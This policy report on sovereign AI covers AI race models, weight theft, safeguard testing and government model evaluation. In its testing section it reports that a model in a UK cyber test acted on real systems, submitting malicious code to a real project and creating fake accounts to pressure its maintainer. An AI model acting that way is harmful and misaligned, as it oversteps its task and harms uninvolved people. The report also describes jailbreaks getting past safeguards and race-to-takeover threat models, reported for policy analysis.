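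The comparison with satellite navigation is weaker on renewal, because a navigation satellite remains useful for more than a decade, while the leading models change every few months. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, the cost after three years would be 8 to 43 times the original budget. The Austrian institute oiip considers independence at every level implausible for any state except the United States and China, however much it spends. China's progress suggests that a very large country can achieve much of this independence. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI.

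The Tony Blair Institute wants each country to become indispensable by concentrating on a few things that others need, such as specialised models, data, energy or components. Sim and colleagues advise Britain against building a rival to the big American cloud providers, citing the collapse of UKCloud, a British-owned provider. They want the EU to act early in quantum computing, where no technology dominates yet and Europe already makes important parts such as lasers and cooling systems. They would have the EU hold any resulting chokepoint in reserve as a deterrent, within an alliance. A specialised industry also brings in money when no country is making threats, as ASML has done for the Netherlands.

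Sim and colleagues acknowledge most of the difficulties the Dutch have faced, including American pressure and the risk of ruining the company. They add that using a chokepoint encourages customers to develop substitutes, and that a government in a market economy cannot simply tell a private company to join a diplomatic dispute. Specialising looks like good industrial policy, but a country should not rely on it to keep services such as hospital chatbots running.

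Woodward and Rogoyski think small and middle powers should use foreign frontier models while preparing to lose them. They recommend access guarantees between governments, domestic computing for inference, open-weight models in reserve and shared regional capacity. The Turing Institute's roadmap takes a similar approach. Most of this is affordable, and while access lasts, a country gets better AI than it could build itself. Song and colleagues would add minimum allocations of computing and promises not to interrupt service, which groups of neighbouring countries could negotiate together. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that countries that wait too long to make such arrangements may have to accept whatever terms they can get.

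Chinese open models may be a less independent fallback than they seem. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own users' access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if it asked its allies to do the same, it could end up controlling both their main supply and their fallback. A ministry could keep the copies it already had, but it might have to choose between updating them and staying on good terms with Washington.

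Countries have reason to be suspicious of anyone selling sovereignty. Yew and colleagues argue that chip and cloud companies are defining sovereignty in ways that expand their own business. In Saudi Arabia, Aramco, then an American oil company, presented itself as a partner in building the nation, much as Nvidia does today. They also describe how Britain's Anglo-Iranian Oil Company used royalty formulas in disputes with Iran, which turned a political question about who controlled the oil into a technical one about how to divide the profits. When producing countries later took over their oil, they still depended on foreigners, who had mostly taught local people to operate the equipment and kept the engineering and research elsewhere.

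Nvidia's training programmes carry a similar risk. The company reports training more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and Yew and colleagues note that production use of its NeMo software requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, a country with a 10,000-chip national cluster would pay Nvidia $45 million a year on top of the cost of the hardware. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much knowledge stays in the country, as Saudi Arabia now scores suppliers on local training, salaries and research.

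The critics are right about what governments should ask of suppliers, but buying from a foreign company doesn't always deepen dependence. India's subsidised chips are useful even if Nvidia profits from them. In the history of oil, ownership gave producing countries leverage only when buyers could not replace the supply, a lesson that Yew and colleagues do not develop. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, but Western companies boycotted it, other countries supplied the difference, and its exports nearly stopped. After an American- and British-backed coup in 1953, a group of Western companies took over running the industry. In 1973 Arab producers cut output together, at a time when the United States had little spare capacity, and the price roughly quadrupled.

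### How often, how costly and for how long

These strategies differ partly because their supporters disagree about the risks. Those who expect frequent cut-offs will pay more for independence, while those who think a six-month lag is harmless will be satisfied with an open model.

The record on cut-offs is very short. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites the American licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chips for China in 2025, which Washington later reversed, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Only the June order took models on general sale away from friendly countries. One such event in the 3.7 years since OpenAI released GPT-4 says little about the future. If these orders come at random and at a steady rate, the usual 95 per cent limits for a single observed event are 0.025 and 5.57 expected events, which gives:

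0.025 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 0.007 a year, and 5.57 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 1.5 a year

The true rate could be between once in about 150 years and three times in two years, and it probably changes with each American administration. That uncertainty is a reason to take cheap precautions, such as a tested fallback. A national frontier model is worth its cost only if long cut-offs are fairly likely.

The disadvantage of a lag is easier to measure. Woodward and Rogoyski report results from the joint British and American test of Kimi K3. The model achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 software flaws, while the best closed models averaged about 20. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models finished six or seven times. Testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen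 a smaller difference.

A country's cyber defenders therefore have good reason to want the newest models. But the AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski describe relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They argue that a country with limited resources gains more protection today by fixing these weaknesses than by training a model. This weakens the case for building models domestically, even for cyber defence, where being behind does the most harm.

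ASML's history is discouraging for governments that hope to create a chokepoint. ASML began in 1984, and subsidies covered around half of its research budget in the early years. In 1996 the US Congress cut funding for EUV research, and the American chipmaker Intel organised a group of companies to continue it. ASML was allowed to join partly because tensions with Japan kept its rivals Nikon and Canon out. EUV machines did not produce chips in large numbers until 2019. The Dutch state helped, but it could not have planned the American budget cut or the exclusion of ASML's rivals.

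A chokepoint can also disappear. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a chokepoint's power depends on market share, stocks, the cost of switching and the time others need to build new capacity. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that tighter limits on sales would push Chinese companies to develop their own tools faster. A small state can hold a chokepoint for decades, as the Dutch have, but each time it uses the chokepoint, it gives others a reason to develop alternatives.

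### Six kinds of control compared

The ratings below are for a middle power facing a refusal by the United States. A very large market or a group of countries acting together would score higher on leverage.

| Control over | Continuity | Renewal | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Strong with a domestic operator, because installed chips need no foreign permission to run | Weak, because nearly all replacements fall under American export rules | Weak, because suppliers have plenty of other buyers, though cheap energy helps before a site is built |
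| Weights | Strong, because nobody can recall a copy | Moderate, because the next version depends on foreign developers or an experienced home team | Weak, because the supplier state loses almost nothing when a country runs its own model |
| Data | Weak, because records alone cannot answer a request | Moderate, because the same data can adapt each new base model | Weak, because developers can usually find similar data elsewhere |
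| Talent | Moderate, because engineers can install and repair a fallback but still need chips and a model | Moderate, because a team that has trained one model can train another if it has the chips | Weak, because researchers can move or work for foreign companies |
| Deployment | Strong if staff have rehearsed a switch to a system outside the supplier state's reach | Moderate, because a buyer that can switch easily can take the best model still on offer | Weak for one country, moderate for the EU, because companies want to keep a large market |
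| Chokepoints | None directly, because a lithography machine cannot run a hospital's chatbot | Weak, because a country might trade access to its product for newer chips but cannot count on it | Moderate, because others would suffer from a cut-off, but American parts and retaliation make the threat hard to carry out |

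## Do more national frontier efforts make a disaster more likely?

A national AI programme can put people in other countries at risk. Developers competing to build the most powerful AI may take less care if another competitor joins them. A new developer also creates another set of capable model weights that somebody could steal, publish or misuse. Both dangers come mainly from models at or near the frontier, and few national programmes are close to building one.

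### A race in which caution costs time

Much of the later work on AI races starts from a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

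Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. When µ is large, ability matters much more than cutting corners, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

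Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case to work through has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will undercut the leader whenever:

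s − Δ > s(1 − e), or, rearranged, s > Δ/e

The leader therefore has to keep its safety at or below Δ/e. It would prefer to be more careful, since a disaster hurts it too, but then it would lose.

With a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. At that level of safety, the trailing team gets 0.2 whether it undercuts or gives up. If the leader chose safety of 0.6, the trailing team would get almost 0.4 by undercutting and 0.3 by giving up, so it would undercut. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

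Suppose a government starts its own frontier effort when the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.7, and e is still 0.5.

| Capability of the new national team | Gap between first and second | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |

A new national team makes a disaster more likely only if it narrows the gap between the first and second teams. A team far behind the leaders doesn't change the risk, and one that overtook everybody by a wide margin would make a disaster less likely.

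### Why extra teams usually raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless find that adding teams generally increases the danger. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

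The last column rises because the average gap between the top two teams, µ/(n + 1), shrinks as the number of teams, n, grows. The gap is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. But the formula assumes that a newcomer is as likely as any other team to be the best. National programmes start behind, with fewer chips and less experience, so the formula overstates the danger from most of them.

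In this model, disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to take risks, whereas a team that knows it is weak does, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. With µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

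Benchmark scores can't be converted into the model's units, but they show which developers are close to each other. In the scores from South Korea's contest, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level, and the best Korean team would have needed 14 more points to place between them. A European programme that pooled many countries' money and chips might manage that, and the model gives most reason to worry about this kind of effort.

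In the model, two companies that are nearly level would take hardly any precautions, but Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, when OpenAI was not far behind. The model leaves out customers, staff, regulators and reputation, all of which companies have to consider. It is therefore a better guide to whether competition reduces precautions than to how much.

### What newer models add

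More recent work by economists points the same way on numbers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies laboratories that decide how much of their computing to spend on making models more capable. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of a commercial prize, but every laboratory shares the extra danger. With N equal laboratories, each takes account of only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. It will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least:

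Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the sum is about 8.3 per cent. If one rule set the same pace for all three laboratories, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25 per cent.

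In Gan's main example the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures follow from it, so they are not forecasts. The increases are more informative. A third competitor adds 22 percentage points, a fourth adds 6 and a fifth adds none, because by then the laboratories are already putting as much computing into research as the example allows. Several companies are already racing, so on these figures one more would add less risk than people might fear. The example also gives every laboratory the same computing power, so it does not fit a much smaller entrant such as a Korean team with 1,000 government chips.

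*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and treats the industry's resources as a fixed pool that they divide between speed and safety. In the model, more of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms. Past a certain number, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, since a disaster would hurt them whether they took part or not. Governments often lump together two policies that have different effects in the model. Starting a new national champion adds a firm, which raises the risk. Giving more resources to existing firms always speeds up AGI, but where there are few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because they can put more into both speed and safety.

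### Does fear of disaster slow a race?

Supporters of racing can accept all this and still say that a country has no choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this case in *Against racing to AGI* before criticising it. The argument is that AGI may be close and whoever controls it first may be able to dominate everyone else, so a country's security would depend on who that was. If a rival is racing, stopping alone looks reckless. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses to work on safety loses security for as long as its rival continues. But the formula has no term for disaster, so a government cannot use it to weigh the risk of falling behind against the risk of disaster.

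Whether states race also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than victory by its most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. In its model, two states each choose either to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control. The cost of losing control, C, is measured as a multiple of the benefit of a safe victory. Suppose the two states are exactly level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what victory requires. The paper's formulas then imply that each state will pause if the other does when C is above about 1.6, but will pause while the other races only when C is above about 8.9.

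Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction will probably put C well above 1.6. A joint pause can therefore be in both states' selfish interest, though either may keep racing because it doubts that the other will pause. Roussel and colleagues expect a stable pause to become harder with more than two states, which is an argument against having many frontier programmes.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of catastrophe will not restrain any country. A catastrophe harms a country equally whether it or its rival causes it, so the harm cancels out when the country compares racing with holding back, and smaller states joining the race would not change this. The two papers differ over whether a country's own decision changes the total danger. Fear gives a country no reason to stop if a rival is certain to build the same risky system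 anyway, but it does if every additional racer raises the risk. A middle power far behind hardly changes the total danger either way, so fear of disaster is an equally weak reason for it to stay out or to join.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer supporters of racing by scoring the outcomes for two countries. If both hold back, they get 3 points each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, they get 2 each, which the paper lowers to 1 after counting added dangers, including misuse, preventive war and a breakdown of nuclear deterrence. Because 1 is still better than 0, racing remains the best reply to a rival who is certain to race, and they leave open what a country should do in that case. Their argument therefore works only if the rival has not yet decided. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*,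 argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a government that announces its programme as an entry in the race could help start the race it fears.

Rivals may also restrain each other without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the danger is small, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up if it is large. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last.

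This model reverses the 2013 model's finding that a race is safest when teams don't know each other's progress. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just makes the leader cut corners. In the newer model, firms can react to each other, and they use the same information to check that their rival is still waiting. A firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before anybody responds, so it is more tempted to stop waiting. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and watch each other closely, so their situation is much closer to the newer model. A secret frontier project in a defence ministry would therefore be more dangerous than a public one of the same size.

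### Races and regulation

The idea of a race can do harm even if a country's own models never come near the frontier, because companies and ministers can use it to argue against safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country could otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that weaker rules do not produce a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri's claim that good regulation often speeds up innovation is less persuasive, because much of the research behind it is about environmental rules.

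A government that owns shares in a model developer, or has staked its prestige on one, has an extra reason to listen when that developer lobbies against safety rules. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the large models that other products build on. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against strict rules. The EU kept binding duties, but made them lighter for many open models. A government that weakens rules to help its national developer may also be giving up safety for very little, because a developer that is far behind will not take the lead however few rules it has to follow.

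### Do national programmes speed up the leaders?

National programmes could speed up frontier progress by funding the leading companies, as Gulf states do when they invest in Anthropic or American data centres. Most government clusters also run on Nvidia chips, so part of each budget helps Nvidia design its next generation. But programmes could also slow the leading companies when chips are scarce, because chips that go to Bristol or Bengaluru are not available to OpenAI. Outside the Gulf, the sums are small compared with what the largest American companies spend, so the effect on the frontier is probably small. National programmes lose researchers to the leading companies but also support some who have left those companies.

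The political effect could be larger. In Clancy and Naugle's causal diagram, a country can grow faster by borrowing foreign models, infrastructure and skilled workers. Once governments start judging their own programmes by a rival's AI power, an arms race may follow, in which each side also tries to damage the other's supplies of chips, electricity or staff. Clancy and Naugle have not yet quantified any of these links. American politicians can already point to China, so a new programme in Canada or India is unlikely to change what Washington does, though a new Chinese or American state programme might.

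### Stolen and published weights

More developers could also spread dangerous abilities, even if nobody is racing. A thief who copies a model's weights gains all its abilities and can remove its safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand the best-funded state attackers. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, and getting to 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. University teams and start-ups that build national models usually have less money for security than OpenAI or Google.

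As an illustration, suppose that each developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance of at least one theft is 14 per cent. With ten it is 40 per cent:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The danger from a stolen model depends on what the thief gains. Anybody can download open-weight models that are several months behind the frontier, and most closed national models are weaker than the best of these. Stealing a weaker national model would be a serious loss for its owner but would give a criminal few new abilities. A national programme adds to the danger once its model is better than anything a criminal could get for free.

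Much the same applies to programmes that publish their weights, because the abilities available to everybody depend on the most capable open model, whoever released it. Figueiredo reported that in June 2026 Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute expected open models to match the cyber skills of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber within months. By September a single Chinese company, Z.ai, had closed much of the gap with GLM-5.3, and the Swiss and Singaporean models made no difference.

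The number of publishers would matter more if the leading ones held back. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing models with strong hacking skills, a European or Korean model could become the most dangerous one that anybody can download, and its makers would have to decide alone whether to publish it. If ten publishers can build such a model, one can put the weights online even if the other nine are careful. Countries that rely on open models as a fallback want many independent publishers so that no single government or company can cut off the supply, but this also makes dangerous releases hard to prevent.

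### Uneven safeguards

Government tests have found large differences between developers' safeguards. In autumn 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models obeyed most openly harmful requests when testers used a well-known jailbreak (a trick for getting round refusals), while the American models tested rarely did. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, so its choice of comparison deserves some caution. But the British institute also reported wide variation in December 2025. It got past the safeguards of every system it tested, in minutes for some and only after hours of expert work for others.

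In a joint exercise led by Singapore, with results published in 2025, safety institutes and other government bodies tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest kind overall. National teams could help here, because engineers who speak Telugu or Swahili are more likely to notice a harmful answer in it. They could also weaken safeguards, because further training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, as 2023 research by a group at Princeton and other institutions showed. A team that adapts a foreign model to its own language therefore has to retest the safeguards, and do so again each time it changes to a new base model.

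Even the strongest safeguards can fail. When Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could apply a better filter for every user at once. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do that for copies people have already downloaded.

### The case for more builders

Models of AI races treat a safe AI as a success whoever controls it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a system that works perfectly for a dictator gives the dictator the full payoff of 1, and everybody else's loss appears only as enmity, meaning how much teams mind a rival winning. Their most practical advice is to encourage teams to merge. By that logic the safest number of teams is one, which would have no rival to limit what it did.

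Many people regard concentration as the greater danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace a world of independent countries with a hierarchy under itself. If such an advantage seemed possible, rivals might attack before anybody achieved it. Less extreme concentration does harm too. The June order showed that one government could withdraw a leading model from the whole world by letter. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of slowing down who warn that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead. If a few models run most hospitals, banks and ministries, one hidden flaw could affect all of them at once.

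More builders would also mean more people who understand how these systems work. With an open project like Apertus, a university researcher can study how training text leads to behaviour, which no outsider can do with a closed model. More safety research would help even if laboratories responded by speeding up. In Gan's example, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if laboratories kept to their old pace. They race faster in response, which raises the risk to 66 per cent, but most of the reduction remains. Much of this research needs open models of moderate size, which a national programme can afford.

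A government could also enter the race to make it safer. UChicago Harris (2026), explaining the work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports that a public project that puts safety before speed could lead private competitors to be more careful, and names Switzerland as a country advancing something similar. The result is less hopeful in the 2013 model. Suppose a public team with a capability of 0.8 insists on total safety. Its score is −0.2, and the two private teams, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, carry on as before with safety of 0.4. The project does no harm, whereas a public team of equal ability that competed to win would have cut safety to 0.2. A safety-first project can do good only if private companies believe that it could reach AGI, and Switzerland's Apertus is a long way from that.

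The same problem limits the argument that more national programmes would prevent a concentration of power. A country running a medium-sized open model could not stop a state with overwhelmingly powerful AI from dominating it. A programme strong enough to do so would have to be close to the frontier, where it would also narrow the gap and push the leaders to hurry. Calling a programme defensive does not avoid this trade-off. Governments can reduce it by focusing on work that limits the leaders without competing with them, such as independent safety research.

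National programmes might also lower enmity in the race, which raises safety as effectively as widening the gap. With a gap of 0.2, halving enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Only the second team's enmity counts directly, so Norway's enmity towards the United States makes no immediate difference. But a country that cannot keep its hospitals and banks running without a foreign supplier has a strong motive to join an attempt to catch up with the leaders. A country with a dependable fallback has less to fear from someone else winning and may be readier to accept an international agreement that leaves others in front.

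## Does sovereign AI help governments test and supervise AI?

A country that does not build frontier AI models still needs to know what other countries' models could do to its banks and hospitals. Officials can find out in three ways. A developer may voluntarily let them test a model, or a law may make inspection a condition of selling in the country. If the developer operates in the country, the government can also give it orders directly.

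| Source of power | Main example | What officials can see | What they can compel | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer shares, often before release | Nothing | A decision by the developer or its home government |
| Law over a market | EU AI Office | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | Disclosure, repairs and withdrawal from sale, backed by fines | The developer's departure from the market |
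| Jurisdiction at home | US government, over OpenAI and Anthropic | Early versions of models, by agreement | Limits on who may use a model | A court ruling |

Britain and the EU gained their powers to test and supervise AI without training a frontier model or making an AI chip. Owning either could still help inspectors, but it could also hinder them.

### How Britain tests models it does not control

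Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (cited in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute has no legal power to demand a model for testing.

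Developers have given UK AISI a good deal of access anyway. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, its testers have had access to models at several stages of development, versions that the public cannot use, internal security information and data about classifiers. The non-public versions matter most, because a tester who has only the public product can find out what its filters block but not what the model could do for a criminal who got past them. UK AISI therefore runs some tests with the safeguards switched off.

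In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview on its simulated 32-step company network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts a month later. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if both versions had a 45 per cent chance of success, a gap of three or more would still appear in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. This is stronger evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had completed that network.

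UK AISI also tracks progress across developers. It estimates how long a task would take a human expert, and then finds the longest tasks that each model completes 80 per cent of the time. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, which means much faster yearly growth:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year, and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year

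Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. Only a tester that gives every company's models the same tasks can plot such a trend, and each model it misses leaves a gap in the data.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK's AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attack did no harm, and AISI has since tightened its test environment.

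### The model that Britain did not get

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times' finding that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, the first time a developer had kept a major model from it. Comparable American organisations had received the model, and Anthropic did not explain why it had withheld it from UK AISI.

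British officials could still read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's own account of its tests, which is detailed and in places unflattering. Mythos 5.1 built complete attacks on an old version of Firefox, with some defences removed, in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". But it ran most of the tests itself and chose the outside testers, who included the evaluator METR and the firms Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan.

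A country can learn only so much about a model by reading its system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Norway's Simula, compares the card with earlier ones and with OpenAI's and Google's, and assesses how open and checkable each is. Simula did not test the models, so it could not say whether the reported results were right. Britain was in much the same position with Mythos 5.1.

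On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a reasonable aim, since tests can reveal which defences will fail. But British networks run much of the same software, and their defenders would have had to wait.

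The United States reversed the request within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that testing would continue, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

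UK AISI very probably tested Anthropic's next release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before it came out on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new system card section by section, and the card's section 6.5.7 is headed "UK AISI Testing". Developers publish these cards at launch to report tests they did beforehand. The section is in the chapter on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so it is unclear whether the institute also repeated its cyber tests. The institute kept its access to OpenAI's models too. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them some extra starting access.

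Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but this may have been a single exception. Around the same time, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson stressed in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic and the institute also published parallel analyses of the July incident on 23 October, so they were evidently still on working terms.

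Others think the episode exposed a lasting weakness. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart.

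The optimists are probably right about Anthropic, which seems to have resumed sharing, but they have more reason to worry about the American government. The September request covered two companies at once, and testing resumed after the American government reversed its position. British skill gives developers a reason to grant access, since they get expert testing in return, but it did not stop a foreign government from interrupting that access.

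### What European law adds

The EU has stronger legal powers but has had worse access to models. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if officials want to investigate a risk to the whole Union. The office can ask for access to the model, including its source code, over the internet or by other technical means, and can bring in independent experts.

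Under Article 93 the Commission can then order a developer to fix the model, restrict its sale or withdraw it. A developer that refuses access or gives false information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of Anthropic's revenue in spring 2026, the company's maximum fine would be about $1.3 billion. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. They do not include approving models before release, so a dangerous model could reach customers before an inspector saw it.

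The AI Office would have a good argument for testing the model underlying Mythos 5.1, because it has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells generally. Officials would also have a company inside the EU to write to, because a subsidiary, Anthropic Ireland, is the legal provider in the European Economic Area. Anthropic could answer that it had not put Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, on the European market.

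Legal power may also make developers less open. RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company has more reason to show an unfinished model to an institute that can only advise it than to an office that can fine it. Inspectors can force a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to make its engineers volunteer their concerns. The EU's code of practice also leaves room for dispute, because it asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term.

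Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let officials check a developer's compliance and investigate risks, but they do not entitle a public body to use the best model for its own work. The Act therefore did little for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which wanted Mythos 5 mainly to prepare Europe's defences. ENISA lost its promised access in the June shutdown. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA began testing the model on 10 September, three months after selected partners got it. Mythos 5.1 was then nine days old, and ENISA did not have it.

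### What Washington can compel

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, participating developers show "covered models" to the American government before other trusted partners. RUSI notes that the threshold for coverage is classified, whereas the EU's powers have a published legal basis. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models officials should have tested or what they looked for.

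Developers can in theory refuse government requests, but the US government can, for example, stop the exports of a company on its territory, blacklist it as a supplier or threaten it with the Defense Production Act. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

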